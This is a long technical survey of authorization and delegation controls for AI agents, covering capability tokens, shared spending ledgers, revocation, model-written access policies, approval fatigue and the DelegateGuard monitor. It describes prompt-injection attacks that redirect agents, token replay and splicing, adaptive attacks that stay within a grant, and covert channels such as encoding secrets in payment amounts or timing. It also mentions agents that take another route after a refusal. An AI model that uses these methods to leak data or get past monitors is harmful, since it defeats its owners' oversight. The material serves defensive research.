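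CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model writes the whole plan as a short program from the user's request alone. A second model extracts details from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which a policy checks at every tool call. The plans are written in restricted Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove anything about a plan before it runs.

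The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, from Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft, instead keeps one label for the whole session. Before the session starts, it combines the policies of all the tools by taking the strictest value of each setting. During the session, the recorded sensitivity can rise but never fall. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reads public documents and then salary data. When it tries to upload a file to an outside service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

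This is simple to implement and only ever narrows permissions, but it is coarse. In its default mode, the system rejected 95 of the 120 possible pairs of policies in a sample catalogue of 16. That count depends on how the researchers assigned the policies to sensitivity levels. It was made without running an agent and doesn't measure how many attacks the system stops. The catalogue's email policy was incompatible with all the others, so an agent under these settings couldn't read an invoice and send an email in the same session.

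## Passing grants from agent to agent

When the bookkeeping agent gives part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs a credential that the mail service will accept. The easiest option is to give it a copy of the bookkeeping agent's own credential. The sub-agent can then pay suppliers even though its job is only to mail alice, and anyone who redirects it with planted text can make payments too. Because both agents use the same credential, the services' logs don't show which one made a payment, and the owner can't revoke the sub-agent's access without also revoking the bookkeeping agent's.

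Dantuluri and Sundi built a small runtime with one broad credential for every agent and a model that judges whether its own actions are allowed. They tried four attacks: making an agent misuse authority it legitimately held, replaying a stolen credential, acquiring permissions beyond the task, and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded, as one would expect without outside checks.

If the bookkeeping agent can hand over only a narrower grant, an attacker who controls the sub-agent can only mail alice. Adding more sub-agents to the chain doesn't give the attacker more authority, because narrowing at every step keeps the whole chain within the root grant. But this guarantee applies to each chain separately, so it doesn't limit what several sub-agents can do together. It also doesn't determine how quickly the owner can revoke authority.

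### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's draft standard defines Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs), which add delegation to OAuth. Niyikiza first submitted it in March 2026, as an individual, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The second version, from June 2026, expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it.

An AAT lists the tools an agent may call and sets a constraint on each argument. It also names its holder's public key. Here are two tokens in simplified notation, one for the bookkeeping agent and one that it wrote for the sub-agent:

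```
                  root token                     sub-agent's token
signed by         the owner's token issuer       bookkeeping agent
holder's key      bookkeeping agent              sub-agent
depth, maximum    0, 2                           1, 1
expires           18:00                          09:10

send_mail         to: alice or bob               to: alice
                  attachment: anything           attachment: may.pdf

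pay_supplier      payee: northgate or harbour    (not listed)
                  amount: over 0, up to 500
```

If a token constrains any of a tool's arguments, the monitor rejects calls that omit a constrained argument or include an unconstrained one. A derived token must therefore constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent. If the sub-agent's token added a constraint on `cc`, every email it permitted would need a `cc` field, which the root token does not allow. If the parent token has no constraints on a tool, the derived token can add any constraints on it.

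The monitor uses the draft's fixed rules to check that each of the parent's constraints contains the corresponding derived one. The June version dropped path patterns, regular expressions, CEL conditions and negation, which also removed the faulty rule that accepted a wider path pattern. Niyikiza kept exact values, numeric ranges, lists of allowed or excluded values, two conditions on lists, a wildcard, and combinations with "and" and "or".

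The remaining rules still block some harmless changes. If a root token permits mail to anyone except mallory, its holder can't narrow that to alice, because no rule compares an exact value with a list of exclusions. Each constraint also covers a single argument, so a token can't limit its holder to sending either the summary to alice or the full invoice to bob. This makes grants somewhat less precise, but it also makes it safe to compare arguments one at a time.

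The owner needs an extension to the draft to permit a whole folder. Each extension must include a comparison procedure that always finishes, never accepts a wider constraint and gives the same result in every implementation. The draft sketches such a procedure for folders, which resolves `..` before comparing paths, and mentions Cedar as a possible basis for richer conditions. Formal verification of the basic rules is still in progress. An automated search found no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values, which is good evidence but not a proof.

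### Verifying one call

At 09:05 the sub-agent calls `send_mail(to="alice", attachment="may.pdf")`. It signs a proof of possession, a short statement that contains a fresh identifier, the time, its token's identifier, the tool's name and the full arguments. It then sends the proof and both tokens with the call. The mail service needs only the issuer's public key to check them:

1. It checks the tokens' sizes and makes sure that no token appears twice.
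2. It verifies the root token's signature with the issuer's public key, and checks that the token has depth 0 and hasn't expired.
3. It verifies the signature on the sub-agent's token with the holder's key named in the root token. Only the bookkeeping agent could have made this signature.
4. It compares the two tokens. The depth rises by exactly one and stays within the root's maximum of 2, and 09:10 is before 18:00. The list of recipients contains alice, "anything" covers `may.pdf`, and leaving out payments is a narrowing.
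5. It computes a hash of the root token and compares it with the one stored in the sub-agent's token.
6. It checks the call against the sub-agent's token. The tool is on the list, the call has both arguments and no others, and their values satisfy the constraints.
7. It verifies the proof with the sub-agent's key, checks that the arguments in the proof match those in the call, and checks that the proof is no more than about 30 seconds old.
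8. It sends the email.

The hash in step 5 matters when the bookkeeping agent holds two root tokens that both permit mail to alice, for example one for May's invoices and one for June's. Without the hash, the sub-agent could present its May token under the June root. The sub-agent would gain no new recipients, but the log would record the wrong task, and revoking the May root wouldn't stop it.

| Attempt | Why the mail service refuses it |
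|---|---|
| The sub-agent mails bob | Step 6: its token permits only alice |
| The sub-agent writes a new token that adds bob | Step 4: `to: alice` doesn't contain bob, and depth 2 exceeds the maximum of 1 |
| The sub-agent presents the root token alone | Step 7: it doesn't have the bookkeeping agent's private key |
| A thief copies both tokens | Step 7: the thief doesn't have the sub-agent's private key |

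Neil Madden questioned the design on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the value needed to recover the wider version, whereas the chain that a sub-agent presents includes its parent's complete, still-valid token. The draft's author, posting as Niki (2026), replied that this was deliberate, because an agent may need to create several narrower tokens and keep using its own. A copied parent token is useless without the parent's private key.

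The guarantee therefore depends on the agents keeping separate keys. The March version required a new key whenever authority passed from a token for delegating to one for calling tools. The June version has only one kind of token, and it recommends but does not require separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools. If the bookkeeping agent and its sub-agent share a process and a key, the sub-agent can present the root token alone, and every check will pass.

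AATs are also larger, at one to four kilobytes each, compared with 385 bytes for the example Biscuit token with an added check. Chains of AATs are often too large for the request headers that web servers accept, so the draft recommends putting them in the request body.

### AGENTCAP's order and its tests

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system with much smaller grants. Before each tool call, the agent requests a token from a policy engine that covers one action on one resource. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

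An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. For a token `τ`, let `a` be the action, `r` the resource, `b` the number of calls it permits, `e` the expiry time and `d` the number of further delegations allowed. The delegated token `τ'` has to satisfy this condition:

```
τ' ⊑ τ   when   a' = a,   r' = r,   b' <= b,   e' <= e,   d' < d
```

All five comparisons are transitive, so the order is too. The depth must fall at every step, so a token with depth 3 can start a chain of at most three more tokens. Checking the order takes two equality tests and three numeric comparisons, and doesn't require a solver.

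Because the scheme is this simple, an agent can't narrow the resource when it passes on a grant. An agent with a token for `/invoices/` can't give its sub-agent access to only `/invoices/2026/` unless somebody has already defined a separate capability for that folder. The gateway follows the chain from the last token back to the first. At each step it checks the signature, the order and whether anyone has revoked the token, and it finishes by checking the policy engine's signature on the first token.

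Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs, and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, with 1,054:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack without AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
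| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

Without attacks, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either aimed only at the agent's written answer or used an argument or data field that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive or untrusted.

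On the same AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks but completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. The comparison favours AGENTCAP because its developers wrote its policies by hand from the tools' schemas and descriptions of the users' tasks, while GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each run. Each configuration ran only once, and none of the attackers adapted to AGENTCAP.

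Both benchmarks use a single agent, so these results don't measure delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from small scripted scenarios, in which AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in an unrelated session. Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

cA2A had a larger test. It extends A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, whose signed "agent cards" identify an agent but don't limit the authority it receives from another. Wei and Xiong summarise a technical report on cA2A that describes narrowing checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The software also rejected credentials replayed within a chain or spliced in from another one. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop, or roughly 1.1 milliseconds for a chain of five. Generated chains are good for finding faults in the comparison code, but they can't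 show whether real agents would pass on only what a sub-task needs.

### Two sub-agents with 300 each

Suppose the bookkeeping agent may spend 500 in total and gives two sub-agents budgets of 300 each. Together, the sub-agents can spend 600.

A monitor that verifies one chain at a time can't detect this, because neither sub-agent's chain contains any record of the other. With offline tokens, the bookkeeping agent could write a third or even a tenth token for 300 without anybody else knowing. AGENTCAP's order has the same gap, since an agent with a budget of five calls could give three to each of two sub-agents.

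AATs don't have budgets. A limit on `amount` applies to each payment separately, so even one sub-agent could spend 600 by paying 300 twice. Checking the agent's plan beforehand doesn't catch this either, at least in Wei and Xiong's model, which treats planned effects as a set and so counts two identical payments once. Wei and Xiong leave the amounts to a ledger.

The bookkeeping agent could divide the money in advance, giving 300 to one sub-agent and 200 to the other. This keeps spending within the limit if the monitor counts what each sub-agent spends, but neither sub-agent can use money the other doesn't need. It also relies on the bookkeeping agent to divide the money correctly, which an attacker who controls the agent won't do.

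A shared ledger enforces the total whatever the agents do. Before each payment, the monitor reserves the money:

```
reserve(amount):
    if spent + reserved + amount > 500, refuse
    otherwise, add amount to reserved
```

Here is how the ledger might handle requests from two sub-agents, A and B:

| Event | Reserved | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to pay 300, and the ledger accepts | 300 | 0 | 200 |
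| B asks to pay 300, and the ledger refuses | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| B asks to pay 150, and the ledger accepts | 450 | 0 | 50 |
| A's payment goes through | 150 | 300 | 50 |
| The bank rejects B's payment | 0 | 300 | 200 |

The reservation has to be atomic, or A and B could both pass the test for 300 while the ledger still shows 500 left.

With atomic reservations, `spent + reserved` can never exceed 500, because a new reservation has to pass the test, a completed payment only moves money from `reserved` to `spent`, and a cancelled payment reduces the total. This holds for any number of sub-agents making requests in any order. If a sub-agent has its own limit of 300 and recruits helpers, each of their payments has to fit within both limits, and the ledger must reserve from both budgets or neither.

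Wei and Xiong prove a similar result for shared limits, provided that reservations are atomic, the monitor refuses payments when the ledger is down, and it can resolve uncertain outcomes. Suppose the bank makes A's payment but its reply gets lost. If the monitor treats the payment as failed and releases the 300, the sub-agents can spend it again. The monitor has to keep the money reserved until it confirms whether the payment went through, and any retry must use the same payment number so that the bank pays only once.

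### Central checks and self-contained tokens

The ledger has to be online for every payment, so an agent that spends money can't work entirely offline. If the agent needs a server anyway, that server could also make the other decisions. A gateway with a central Cedar policy works this way and can keep running totals across all agents, but an agent without access to the policy store can't use the gateway to restrict a helper.

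Dantuluri and Sundi use a broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation and then checks every call. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, excluding network time. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, though random forgeries would fail against any sound signature scheme. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. As with macaroons, checking the tokens requires the secret key that signed them, so other companies' services would have to call the broker.

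With an AAT or a Biscuit token, by contrast, a service at another company can verify the limits by itself, and agents can delegate while the owner's servers are down. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026), a draft intended to converge with Niyikiza's, describes offline verification as a complement to an online delegation server. Using both seems right for the bookkeeping agent. Its tokens can limit who may read which data and whom they may mail, while payments also go through the ledger.

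### Revocation and replay

Suppose the owner discovers at 09:06 that an attacker controls the sub-agent, whose token expires at 09:10. A service that verifies tokens offline will keep accepting the sub-agent's calls for four more minutes. The AAT draft leaves revocation to other documents and relies on short lifetimes, ideally no longer than one tool call for the last token in a chain. It recommends that no token last more than 90 days, but that limit would be far too long for most agents.

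A later document may add revocation along chains, which would work much like revocation of Biscuit's blocks. The IETF's July 2026 draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, instead builds on an existing OAuth method for exchanging one token for another and specifies immediate revocation down the chain. Neither approach can recall an email that the sub-agent has already sent.

AGENTCAP checks for revocation at every step of the chain and can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or suspicious call reduces it by 30%. After three such calls the score is 0.274, and AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could also easily stop the work by planting text that makes the agent request three forbidden calls. The sample banking policy requires a score of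 0.8 to send money, so even one refusal, which lowers the starting score to 0.56, would block an agent from sending money. At the default recovery rate, it would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8.

Replay is a separate problem because an attacker can repeat a valid request without any key. Suppose someone copies the sub-agent's signed request to pay 200 and sends it again 20 seconds later. The tokens, arguments and signature are still correct, and the proof of possession is still recent enough. The time limit alone allows replays for about a minute, which Niyikiza accepts only for calls that do no harm when repeated. For payments and deletions, the monitor has to record each proof's identifier and reject repeats.

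If two payment servers accept the same tokens but keep separate records, each could accept the same proof once. They need a shared record or proofs that name the intended server. The record also doesn't catch a repeated payment when an honest agent retries after a timeout, because the agent signs a new proof with a new identifier. Each payment therefore still needs its own number.

### Who may limit re-delegation

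In most capability systems, the holder of a grant decides how to narrow it for others, since only the holder knows how it will divide the work. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, argue that when companies share data, the data's owner should also help decide how the grant is narrowed. The owner signed a contract with the other company, not with the sub-agents that company's agent recruits.

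Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that contains commercial quantities, the names of the companies involved, and public facts such as the country of origin. The agreement lets a customs agent read the public facts and the quantities, and the names only in anonymised form. The data owner also sets a ceiling for sub-agents, which may read only the public facts, may use them only for customs clearance, and may not delegate further. A sub-agent that checks the product's classification stays within this ceiling. The policy server would refuse one that looks up the recipient company, whatever access the customs agent wanted to give it. The owner can set these limits without knowing how the agent will divide its work.

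Lee and Lee haven't tested this part of their design, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. Every action needs a decision from the policy server. Revoking the agreement stops the whole chain, and cutting off a single sub-agent requires amending the contract. The ceiling also limits only what a sub-agent can get from the server, so the customs agent can still look something up itself and paste the result into the sub-agent's prompt. Preventing that requires a system that tracks data, such as ChainCaps.

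In Niyikiza's draft, root tokens set a maximum delegation depth. If that maximum is too low, an agent that can't create a narrower token is more likely to share its own. A strict ban on delegation could therefore bring back the shared credential that narrowing was meant to replace, so the owner has more to gain from limiting what sub-agents may read than from keeping chains very short.

AATs could express such a ceiling, although the draft doesn't describe this use. The data owner would issue two root tokens to the customs agent. One would cover the public facts and the quantities and have a maximum depth of 0, so the agent could use it but not derive another token from it. The other would cover only the public facts and have a maximum depth of 1. The customs agent could then give a sub-agent access to any part of the public facts, and any service could verify the limit offline.

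## Choosing the first grant, and the harm it still allows

Narrowing keeps every later grant within the root grant, but it can't correct a mistake in the root grant. If the business owner accidentally lets the bookkeeping agent mail anyone, every monitor in the chain will approve a mail to an attacker, because the grant allows it. An administrator can write the root grant by hand, or a language model can write it from a description of the task, with or without software that checks the draft using logic.

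### Grants that people write

An administrator knows the company's rules but has to anticipate what each task will need. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants tried to do this by writing rules for categories of consequences, such as the sharing of private data. A rule could allow such actions, forbid them or make the agent ask each time. Participants put off most of the decisions, with 114 of their 140 rules telling the agent to ask.

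This was difficult partly because three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so allowing a whole category would permit too much and forbidding it would block useful work. Private data was easier, because a complete ban would have stopped every unwanted action without blocking any required one.

### Grants that a language model writes

A model can write a new grant for every task in seconds. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) measured how accurately models turn written requirements into Cedar. A solver compared each policy with ceilings, the most it may permit, and floors, the least it must permit. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the 375 test requirements but passed every check for only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed every check for 30.7%. A single failed check fails the whole policy, though,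 and both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. A small model trained on such tasks did better, passing every check for 46.9% of the requirements.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, finance managers can pay invoices only in business hours. An invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is working from the company's network. A natural draft, in shortened form, is:

```
permit payments when { business_hours && invoice_approved }
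permit payments when { on_company_network }
```

The second rule should lift only the condition about approved invoices, but it also permits payments at midnight. The correct condition is `business_hours && (invoice_approved || on_company_network)`.

The *RAISE* figures combine policies that permit too much with policies that permit too little. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports errors that mostly widened access. A model that wrote Rego policies in one attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. Often it set the default to deny but wrote no explicit prohibition, so another rule could still permit the action. It also left out the relevant condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on an item's status. In one kind of error, a permission for "the assigned nurse" became a permission for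 every nurse. Wildcards can also widen access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The broader pattern would also match a folder called `project-payroll`.

### Checking a model's draft with logic

Amazon's AgentCore checks a model's draft before anyone uses it. AWS describes the process:

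1. An administrator describes in English which tools the agent may call and under what conditions.
2. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
3. AgentCore generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and checks that the policy refers only to tools and arguments that exist.
4. Cedar Analysis looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
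5. The errors guide corrections to the draft.

For example, a draft might permit a discount if an order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100, or comes from a Platinum customer. The solver can prove that this draft permits the discount on every order. AWS reports that the process makes policies significantly more accurate but gives no figure.

These checks catch policies that would be wrong for almost any purpose. The faulty payment policy would pass them, because it permits some payments, refuses others and contains no contradiction. To catch that mistake, the solver needs a separate statement of what the administrator wanted.

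*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a statement by splitting the requirements into small conditions, which a reviewer approves one at a time. Software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A model then writes the policy, and the solver returns each failure to the model, with a counterexample if there is one, until the policy passes. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 89.0% of 200 cases with reference policies, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

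The reviewer remains the weak point. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download the tracks on their band's album. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download them. No later check can detect this error, because every later check uses the same schema. Using a language model as the reviewer saves time, but it may misread a requirement the same way as the model that wrote the draft.

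FORGE takes a different approach to translating English rules into Datalog. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) defines two checks. Coverage means that every English requirement has at least one Datalog rule. To check this, the software numbers the requirements and makes each rule cite one. Faithfulness means that a requirement justifies every Datalog rule. To check this, a model translates each rule back into English without seeing the original wording, and the software compares the result with the requirement. The software also compares the policy's decisions on recorded runs with those of a language model that has read the English rules.

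All ten airline policies that the developers produced this way agreed with the model on every recorded decision. But in 15 new runs each, their success rates ranged from 53% to 100%, while a handwritten policy succeeded in all 15. Most failures in the final version of the process occurred because the policy blocked a cancellation it should have permitted. The main mistake was requiring an approved reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance. All three cancellations in the recorded runs were improper, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed with the recordings.

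Neither a solver nor a comparison with past runs can determine what the owner intends. An administrator could write a broad ceiling on permissions once, and a model could then draft a smaller grant for each task. Cedar's `implies?` function can prove that the draft stays within the ceiling. A draft that passes this check might still be too wide for its task, but a mistake by the model could not grant more than the ceiling allows. This conclusion follows from how Cedar compares policies, not from an experiment.

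### Which requirements can become rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many written safety requirements ordinary software can enforce. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. About 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". They then classified the requirements of two benchmarks with checkable rules, and of a third for which language models had written the rules:

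| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that rules can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Together these make up 93 of 126, or 74%. Of the 93, 88 need only simple checks, such as whether the customer owns the ticket they want to cancel. The other five require the software to track the order of calls or the flow of information.

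The requirements that rules couldn't enforce were mainly of four kinds:

- Tone and style, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- Bans on made-up information.
- Procedures for a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

Developers can make some of these enforceable by changing them. For instance, software could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but it would then refuse customers who ask in any other words.

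Enforcing the rules with software checks worked much better than putting the same enforceable rules in the prompt. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one of them in 52% of runs on airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20%. Software checks made these violations impossible, and the share of completed tasks rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5. Those increases could be due to chance, but a rise from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench was statistically significant. Policies that restrict an agent after it reads untrusted data usually interfere with tasks more, because they also block legitimate calls, whereas most of these rules block only actions that no task should include.

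The results apply to agents with narrow jobs. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole. It is much harder to list in advance what a general assistant may do, so its developers often have it ask the user.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Approval prompts let an owner start with a narrow grant and widen it only when a task needs more, but people approve a lot of what agents request. In the study where participants wrote their own rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted.

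*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports show that many users stop reading prompts, but they can't show how well prompts work overall because they leave out the times when a prompt prevented a mishap.

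*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Software therefore shouldn't treat a hundred approvals as a request for permanent permission. The study also notes that agents look for another route to the same effect after a refusal, so a refusal should cover the effect and not just one command.

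*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a design that ties each approval to an exact effect. The design averaged 0.75 prompts per ordinary AgentDojo task, and the agent completed all 97 tasks with simulated approvers. The paper also simulated approver fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. In that simulation, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the dangerous calls. The simulation doesn't show how quickly real users tire.

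Better approval prompts may help too. A series of permitted actions can add up to something the user has forbidden, and a prompt that describes only the last action won't show this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a screen that explains the combined consequence with a log containing the same evidence. People using the screen made fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

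Approval prompts seem most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as adding a new outside recipient to a grant. Someone answering prompts all day can't be expected to be as careful as the reviewer who stopped every attack in Progent's tests, so the grant has to limit the damage even if the user approves everything it allows them to approve.

### What planted text can do within a correct grant

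Suppose that the root grant says exactly what the owner wanted. Wei and Xiong prove that data cannot widen authority under such a grant. Their monitor receives grants, credentials and effect contracts through a signed channel. Everything else, including documents, tool results and messages from other agents, is data. If `C` is the set of effects the grant permits, the proof goes as follows:

1. Data can influence the agent's choice of call and arguments, but it cannot change `C` or the contracts. A planted sentence that claims to be a new grant has no valid signature.
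2. The monitor works out the effects of the call that the agent actually requests, and allows it only if they are all in `C`.
3. Every permitted effect is therefore in `C`, whatever the data contains.

The planted words "also copy finance-bob" therefore fail if the grant permits disclosing the summary only to Alice. But if the owner has approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the same words can lead the agent to choose Bob. The monitor allows this because the owner left that choice open and the attacker hasn't widened the grant.

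Wei and Xiong would let only designated sources of evidence, such as a staff directory, settle a choice like this. An ordinary document could supply text for the summary but could not select its recipient. To enforce that, the monitor needs the kind of tracking that FORGE and ChainCaps provide to identify which source determined the recipient.

An owner can also fix every argument in advance. The grant alone then determines which effects are permitted, but planted text can still influence which of them happen, in what order and how often. It might cause the bookkeeping agent to stop before paying a supplier, or to send alice the same report fifty times if the grant doesn't limit uses.

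The three expensive hotel bookings that FORGE failed to block on AgentDojo also complied with the policy. The user had set a price limit and asked for the highest rating, but Palumbo and colleagues had no rule for checking those criteria. They could add one, but every such rule requires someone to specify more of the task beforehand, and people often use agents to avoid doing that.

### DelegateGuard and the attacker who stays within the grant

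*DelegateGuard*, from October 2026, tests how much of this harm a monitor can prevent. A grant for an agent that formats a contract summary might look like this:

```
holder       formatting agent
purpose      contract.summarize/format
labels       contract.confidential
operations   transform, transmit
recipients   user.response
depth        0
revoked      no
```

The labels state which kinds of data the agent may handle. The monitor allows an action only if the right agent requests it, its purpose falls within the grant's purpose, and the grant lists the action's operation, recipient and all of its labels. The monitor also checks that nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it, so a sub-agent that starts work after the user has cancelled the task can't do anything.

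The tests use five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. Two small language models requested what the attacker wanted in most of the 45 attacked runs (42 for Qwen2.5-7B and 44 for Llama-3.2-3B). DelegateGuard correctly blocked all of these requests because each exceeded the grant or relied on a revoked grant. Larger models would probably obey fewer of the planted instructions, but DelegateGuard's decisions don't depend on how often a model obeys them.

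A harder test used an attacker who knew the rules. Of its six types of attack, two asked for authority that the grant lacked. The other four tried to stay within it:

- choosing a purpose whose name fits under the permitted one;
- declaring that secret data has no label;
- passing the data through shared memory to another agent;
- putting the secret in a message to a permitted recipient that outsiders can read.

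The developers compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives: no restrictions, a fixed list of permitted recipients, a monitor that checks data labels against recipients, and an output monitor that blocks any text containing a marked secret. Three of the 26 attacks got past DelegateGuard, all in code review, where the permitted recipient is a public comment on a repository. The same three got past the fixed list. The output monitor stopped every attack but also blocked four of the five legitimate actions.

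In ten other cases, DelegateGuard refused an action that the fixed list allowed. In five of them, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled its task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted recipient.

The developers then ran complete tasks, 450 runs in all, with scripted agents:

| Defence | Attacked runs with a leak | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
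| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of recipients | 20% | 100% |
| Label checks | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The 20% leak rate reflects the choice of tasks, since one of the five had a public recipient. When the developers treated every recipient as internal, nothing leaked through DelegateGuard. In a real company, the rate would depend on how many permitted recipients can be observed by outsiders.

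Another test varied the root grant, which trusted software called the adapter writes from templates. With a correct grant, none of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. After the developers added one outside web address for convenience, 30 succeeded, although the monitor was the same. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked all the legitimate work, while adding unneeded labels or delegation depth made no difference in these tests. An owner with limited time should therefore check the list of recipients first.

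### Why a monitor that ignores content cannot stop every leak

The three leaks in code review came from a limit of the monitor's design, not a programming error. *DelegateGuard* shows in Proposition 1 that no monitor can prevent a secret from leaking through a permitted recipient that an attacker can observe if it decides only by holder, purpose, labels, operation, recipient and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends.

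Suppose an agent may post review comments on a public repository, and it knows about a security flaw that the company hasn't announced:

1. The grant permits some harmless comment, such as "Please rename this variable", so the monitor allows it.
2. Take a second comment with the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and recipient, but with text that describes the flaw.
3. The monitor ignores the text and its length, so it has exactly the same information about both comments. It must make the same decision, and allows the second one too.
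4. The attacker reads the comment on the public page.

Refusing both comments would stop the leak, but it would also mean that the agent can't review code.

Step 2 assumes that both comments can carry the same labels. They can if the grant permits using the secret in comments, or if the agent declares its own labels and can lie about them, as in the adaptive test. A monitor that assigns labels based on what the agent has read could block the second comment when the secret has a label the grant doesn't permit. But it would also block harmless comments written after the agent has read the secret, because it can't detect whether a comment contains the secret.

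### Content checks, quantity limits and declassification

The proposition leaves a designer with several remedies, one of which is to check content. The output monitor recognised every secret in the tests because the developers had put a marker in each one. Real secrets have no such marker, and an agent can reword or encode them. The monitor also couldn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate disclosure, so it completed only 20% of the tasks. A language model can recognise some rewording, but Palumbo and colleagues concede that each missed detail is a breach of privacy and that the error rate under attack is still unknown.

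Another remedy is to limit how much information the agent can send. Suppose it can only choose from 16 standard comments. Each comment then conveys at most four bits, since 2⁴ is 16, so the agent would need at least 32 comments to leak a 128-bit key. With a limit of ten comments a day, that takes four days, during which somebody may notice. But the agent can't describe an unusual fault in the code. The limit also does little to protect secrets only a few bits long, such as whether the company will accept an offer.

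Declassification is an authorized release of particular data in a particular form. For example, a trusted program could publish a flaw's severity and withhold its details. In Wei and Xiong's model, an agent can't declassify data by itself, because the authority must come from outside the data it reads. If a person has to approve every release, approval fatigue returns. *DelegateGuard* recommends combining its grants with declassification and content checks, but doesn't implement the combination.

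The easiest remedy, where possible, is to choose a recipient that outsiders can't observe. The agent could post its comments to a private review page, and an employee could publish the ones that are ready.

### Covert channels

Even with all these checks, an agent can leak information through choices that don't look like messages. Suppose an attacker controls an approved supplier, and the bookkeeping agent may pay that supplier any amount up to 500.00. That limit allows 50,000 different amounts in cents, so the amount alone can convey about 15 bits per payment, or nearly two characters of text. Each payment is within the grant, and a check of the agent's emails would not reveal the leak.

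The owner can close this channel by requiring each payment to match an invoice exactly. The agent can still pass information to the supplier by varying when the money arrives.

Wei and Xiong leave covert channels like these to research on confinement, and *DelegateGuard* also excludes side channels that bypass its monitor. Lampson's partial remedy is a fixed pattern, which would work for the payments because the owner could have the bank send them all at noon on Fridays. It is much harder to apply to an agent that also writes emails and edits files, because other people can observe the order and timing of that work, and a fixed schedule would make the agent far less useful.
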